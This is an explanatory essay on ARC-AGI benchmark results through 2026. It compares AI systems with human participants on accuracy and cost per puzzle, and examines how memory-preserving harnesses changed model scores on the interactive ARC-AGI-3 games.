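A system that knows about colours, symmetry and sliding objects still has to work out, from only a few examples, which of them matter in each new puzzle and how they combine. Chollet and colleagues, among the main critics of ARC-specific knowledge, accept that reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence" and can adapt to puzzles some distance from what they know. The Decoder reports that the gains on the static tests required real breakthroughs in AI capabilities.

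CompressARC solved a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, each without having seen any other puzzle, so practice can't explain its results. Its designers built general assumptions about grids into the network, much as people are assumed to bring core knowledge to ARC, but they did not give it the puzzles' rules.

People also come to these puzzles prepared. The adults who took ARC-AGI-2 in San Diego had spent years at school, where they learned to count, compare shapes and apply a general procedure to a new exercise, and many must have played video games or done puzzles for fun. People's scores on matrix problems rise sharply after a short lesson on the rules, so the claim by Chollet and colleagues that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge is too strong, at least for these problems.

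An AI model's preparation still resembles the test more closely than a person's does. The figures for the Tiny Recursive Model imply that it processes about 576 million training examples, many of them altered copies of the same puzzles. Someone who has never seen an ARC puzzle can usually solve one after looking at three examples. But a person also has decades of experience with real objects, and nobody knows how to convert that into a comparable number of training examples.

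Vakde, posting as Evilmathkid in an online discussion, defended learning during the test by comparing it to carrying a textbook into an exam and studying it there. On this view, taking more time than the exam allows would be cheating, but Vakde's network fits within the contest's 12 hours. This is a good defence of networks that start untrained, but it does not apply to systems that learn from large numbers of synthetic puzzles beforehand, because the contest does not limit the computing power developers use before they submit.

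Both sides can be right about the same system, which may have learned how ARC puzzles work as a skill and also be able to find a new rule within that family. Chen's 91.25% is good evidence that a machine can solve new puzzles of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence that it could solve an unfamiliar kind. Designers could test the two separately by leaving a concept out of all the public puzzles and using it only in hidden ones, as Barrett and colleagues did with matrix rules. This test would be more reliable for a network trained only on ARC, because large models may have learned the concept elsewhere.

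### Cost per puzzle

ARC Prize plots scores against cost because it considers efficiency part of intelligence. For people on ARC-AGI-2, the figures to compare are the $17 per puzzle that it paid and the $2 to $5 that it thinks the work could cost. AI costs vary far more:

| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Score | Cost per puzzle tried | Cost per puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver from *Modality-Driven Search* | 72.9% | $38.99 | $53 |
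| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | about $30 | $56 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 | $29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| NVARC | 24.0% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Chen's system | 91.25% | up to $0.42 | up to $0.46 |
| Case and Danger's search program | 13.3% | $0.000035 | $0.0003 |

The figure for Chen's system is an upper limit, based on the contest budget of $50 for 120 puzzles given in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Case and Danger's score is for the public puzzles, and the other scores are for hidden ones.

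In late 2025, the systems that did about as well as an average person cost anywhere from slightly less than the low end of the human estimate to several times the high end. A year later, Chen's system was both cheaper and more accurate than the average person, which makes it more efficient for someone who only wants puzzles solved.

Cost per puzzle is a much weaker measure of efficient learning. The AI costs exclude everything before the test, including the invention of synthetic puzzles and the original training of any language model, just as a participant's pay excludes the cost of their education. Costs also depend on settings. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, about 1,400 times as many, so a high cost does not mean that a puzzle was hard for the system. A low cost doesn't show ability either, since Case and Danger's program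 has by far the lowest cost per solution but fails on most of the puzzles.

At the end of 2025, ARC Prize wrote that engineering was the main obstacle to higher accuracy on the static puzzles, while greater efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. Within a year, four teams had met its accuracy target on a small computing budget, so they had largely achieved efficiency too, if that means low running costs. The networks trained from scratch are more relevant to Chollet's definition of efficiency, which is learning a lot from little experience. The best 2026 result that Faisal reports for such a network is 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, well below the human average. That network has 76 million parameters.

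## AI scores on the interactive ARC games and the conditions of the test

AI scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November. Better models account for much of the rise, but the highest scores also depend on the harness (the software around the model). All scores use RHAE, so 100% means the AI was about as efficient as the typical person who completed the same levels.

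| Model | Month (2026) | ARC Prize's own harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score when the games came out, according to R&D World. Opus 5's score is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and covers only one reasoning setting because ARC Prize had little time for testing. The adapter scores for the last three models are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not list the harness used for each score. Faisal attributes the 100% and the 97.5% to adapters. He gives Fable 5.2's score in the Standard harness as 81.2%, so its 97.7% is almost certainly an adapter score too.

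The top-scoring model depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with an adapter. The scores with an adapter are so close to the maximum that they are weak evidence of which model is better.

Smaller systems have also made progress. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, and the competition's winning systems can run offline. Nobody claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize.

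### What a model remembers between moves

A language model has no memory between requests, so each time it chooses an action, it relies on what the harness supplies. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning. When the record gets too long, the adapter replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

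Suppose that on move 12, after ruling out two other theories, a model works out that a switch opens a door only when a block is on the left. With the adapter, it still has that reasoning on move 13. In the Standard harness, it has only what it wrote in its notes, so if it didn't record the reasoning, it may use more moves retesting a theory it had ruled out.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six reasoning settings. Costs here are rounded to the nearest $100:

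| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

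The harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Extra reasoning probably helps a model more when it must reinterpret the game on every move than when it can build on its earlier thoughts.

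Oddly, Astra's Standard score was twice as high with reasoning switched off as with a little reasoning. One untested explanation is that a model with reasoning switched off writes more of its working in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

When Astra solved the same game at the same setting in both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens in total and were about 3.7 times as fast.

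### OpenAI's analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had found a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model spent a long time on each move and made little progress. OpenAI's researchers traced much of its confusion to two features of the official harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a list of past moves with brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 42 of the games' 64 by 64 grids at one character per cell. People need about 50 actions for level 6 of vc33, so the harness could drop the start of a level from the record before the model finished it.

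The researchers turned on retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI uses in its own products. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. In one game where no leading model had completed more than the first level, Sol completed all six levels. The model was the same in both tests, so this is good evidence that the harness had lowered its score, although OpenAI had an interest in a higher one.

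The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's official score of 30.2% on the private games, which are harder. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human participant scored 48% on the public games, which is consistent with the published level counts that put the average below about 60%. Sol therefore still scored below the average participant after the change. GPT-6 Astra was probably ahead even in the Standard harness, since it scored 62.7% on the private games, which are harder for people too. The choice of harness matters more when comparing Astra with the people who finish the games.

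### Which harness is closer to human conditions

A person who worked out a minute ago that a switch does nothing doesn't have to work it out again. The Provider Adapter is closer to this human condition than the Standard harness, which is more like making someone forget their train of thought after every move and rely on a notebook.

Neither harness matches human conditions exactly, because both let a model keep written notes or reasoning, whereas the participants in San Francisco had no scratch pad. Written text can store exact coordinates and long lists of planned moves, which few people could hold in their heads.

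Harnesses that let a model run code are even further from the conditions human players had. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra built its own software for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

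ARC Prize now reports scores from both of its main harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this if the settings and costs are clear.

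The adapter seems the better choice for comparing a model with a person, because the games are not meant to test how well someone copes with forgetting their own reasoning. Its main disadvantage is that outsiders cannot read the reasoning it preserves, so they have less evidence of how the model solved a game.

Researchers could also follow Firestone's suggestion of giving people the machine's limits by testing them under conditions like those of the Standard harness. For example, people could play a game in relay, with each player new to the game, making one move and leaving notes for the next. If people's scores fell as sharply as Astra's, the gap between Astra's scores on the two harnesses would not be evidence of a weakness specific to AI. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

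### Fewer actions than the median person

On the levels it completed, Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher in 96% of cases, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from the adapter run at maximum reasoning, which scored 98.6%.

A typical finisher would beat the median on about half of the levels, so Astra's 96% is far better than typical. The best person on a level may still have been more efficient than Astra, because some people beat the median too.

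The 51.7% is the average of the savings on each level, which can differ from the saving in total actions. If a system cuts a short level from 10 actions to 2 and a long one from 200 to 180, it saves 80% and 10%, or 45% on average. But its total falls from 210 to 182, a saving of 13%.

Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that an AI system might need far more exploration than a person even when it finished a game. The foundation says this is still true of brute-force methods, but the leading models show a more "binary-like" pattern: once they understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

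A system could score 62.7%, as Astra did, by completing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing efficiently on some levels and failing to complete others. The second is more likely if ARC Prize is right about the pattern described above.

Thinking between actions does not count toward the score. In its notes for one game, Astra wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning three successive changes to the coloured parts of a mechanism. A model can work through a plan like this before acting. People could plan ahead too, but only in their heads and within a time limit.

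Leaving thinking out of the score is easier to defend under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which divides by prior knowledge and experience but not by computation. Thinking about a game, unlike acting in it, brings in no new information about it. But the score also leaves out prior knowledge, which the definition counts. Zeng and colleagues report that no model trained on data from before the games' public release had scored above 30% in the official harness. Later models may have learned from the public games or recordings of them, although that alone would not reveal the rules of the private games.

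People still cost much less than AI per game. If the semi-private set contains half of the 110 private games, Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid participants about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses. For a closer comparison with AI, it also estimates that the energy a participant's brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. But a company's price for its model has to cover hardware and staff as well as electricity.

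### What a low score is evidence of

Before the harness changed, most explanations of the low scores focused on the models. The Decoder reported at the launch that ARC-AGI-3's creators saw the scores below 1% as a sign of how far AI was from human-like adaptability.

In May, ARC Prize looked for specific weaknesses in GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 by writing a winning strategy for each public game and having AI coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributes both models' scores to the patterns this comparison found.

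GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% in July was harder to explain because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any single link is broken, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* contrasted Sol's other achievements with its trouble with the games, although Sol was also the first leading model confirmed to have solved one of the games.

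The contrast seemed to fit ARC Prize's view that AI reasoning is reliable only where training covers the subject. A model might know a lot of mathematics and still fail at a simple game it had never seen. But the two tasks also differed in memory, because a model working on a proof can normally build on its earlier reasoning, while the games' harness discarded that reasoning after every move.

OpenAI's experiment shows that lost memory accounted for only part of Sol's poor performance, because Sol still reached only 38.3% with the settings its developer recommends. The model also mattered a great deal, since Sol scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's own harness and Astra scored 62.7%. Constantin's headline that the high score came from "a harness, not the model" therefore goes too far, but Constantin is right that comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% mixes two different tests. A forum commenter,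 intenex, quotes an OpenAI estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% on the harness where Astra scored 99.9%, which would leave a gap of about 70 points.

In tests by Zeng and colleagues on the public games, models released before Astra scored 1.2% to 20.2% in the basic harness and 86.1% to 99.2% with Schema, the team's program-writing harness. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96.7%. The team concludes that the leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use their knowledge.

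Besides restoring lost memory, Schema checks the model's program against every past move, uses the program to search for plans, and stops a plan when a prediction fails. On the ten hardest public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with all of these tools. Removing any one of them, or replacing the program with written notes, lowered the score to between 52.4% and 62.3%.

Whether a model has the ability therefore depends partly on how the ability is defined. Someone who can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head may do it easily on paper. They didn't learn to multiply from the paper, so they evidently knew how already, but their success doesn't show that they are great at mental arithmetic. Similarly, Sol's score with Schema is good evidence that it could work out the games' rules with tools, and weaker evidence that it could do so without them. Retained reasoning is less of a problem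 because it only lets the model see its own earlier thoughts.

A harness can also suit some games better than others. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35.

A model's recorded reasoning is not enough to show whether the model or the harness caused a failure. The errors ARC Prize found in May may all have been real, but a model that keeps returning to a theory it has already disproved may be bad at revising its theories, or the harness may have deleted the disproof. To find out which, researchers have to change what is kept in the model's memory and test it again.

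The same caution applies to current low scores. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 78% of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles in October, above the human average, but scored 5.8% on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61% on the puzzles and 2.8% on the games. These models may be poor at learning by acting, or they may have lost track of long games in a harness that did not suit them. The harness is a less convincing explanation when a model still does badly with the memory features it was designed to use.

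### Reactions and ARC-AGI-4

OpenAI states in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do, but it does not consider Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games cover only a small part of that ability, because each has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

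The foundation had said from the start that a top score would not prove AGI. At launch, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* nevertheless described the test as an alarm for AGI, though it also quoted Chollet's more modest claim that any rapid improvement would represent real progress toward AGI. The scores have since improved rapidly, so by Chollet's standard that progress has occurred.

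The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, also saw a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) writes that Astra's compact notes vindicate his long campaign for symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly. The notes are good evidence that Astra writes such models down, but weaker evidence of how it works internally. The Standard harness also encourages compact notes, since little else of a model's thinking carries over from move to move.

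Marcus called his verdict very tentative. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. Later results on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, partly answer this question. Zeng and colleagues report that Astra, in the basic harness, won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum reasoning effort and 11 at medium. Its ability therefore extends beyond coloured grids, although these games also have fixed rules and definite ways to win.

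By December, according to Faisal, ARC Prize was saying that AI work on the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations relied on the same abilities as the ARC-AGI-3 games, namely finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. The foundation concluded that the leading systems can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally.

ARC Prize plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to measure what the foundation calls the "invention gap", using tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

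A human baseline for such a test will be harder to define. Unlike a grid or a game level, a task that asks for an invention may have no single right answer, and most people rarely invent something on demand in a 90-minute session. The foundation may have to judge the quality of people's ideas and decide whether to compare AI systems with members of the public or with professional inventors.
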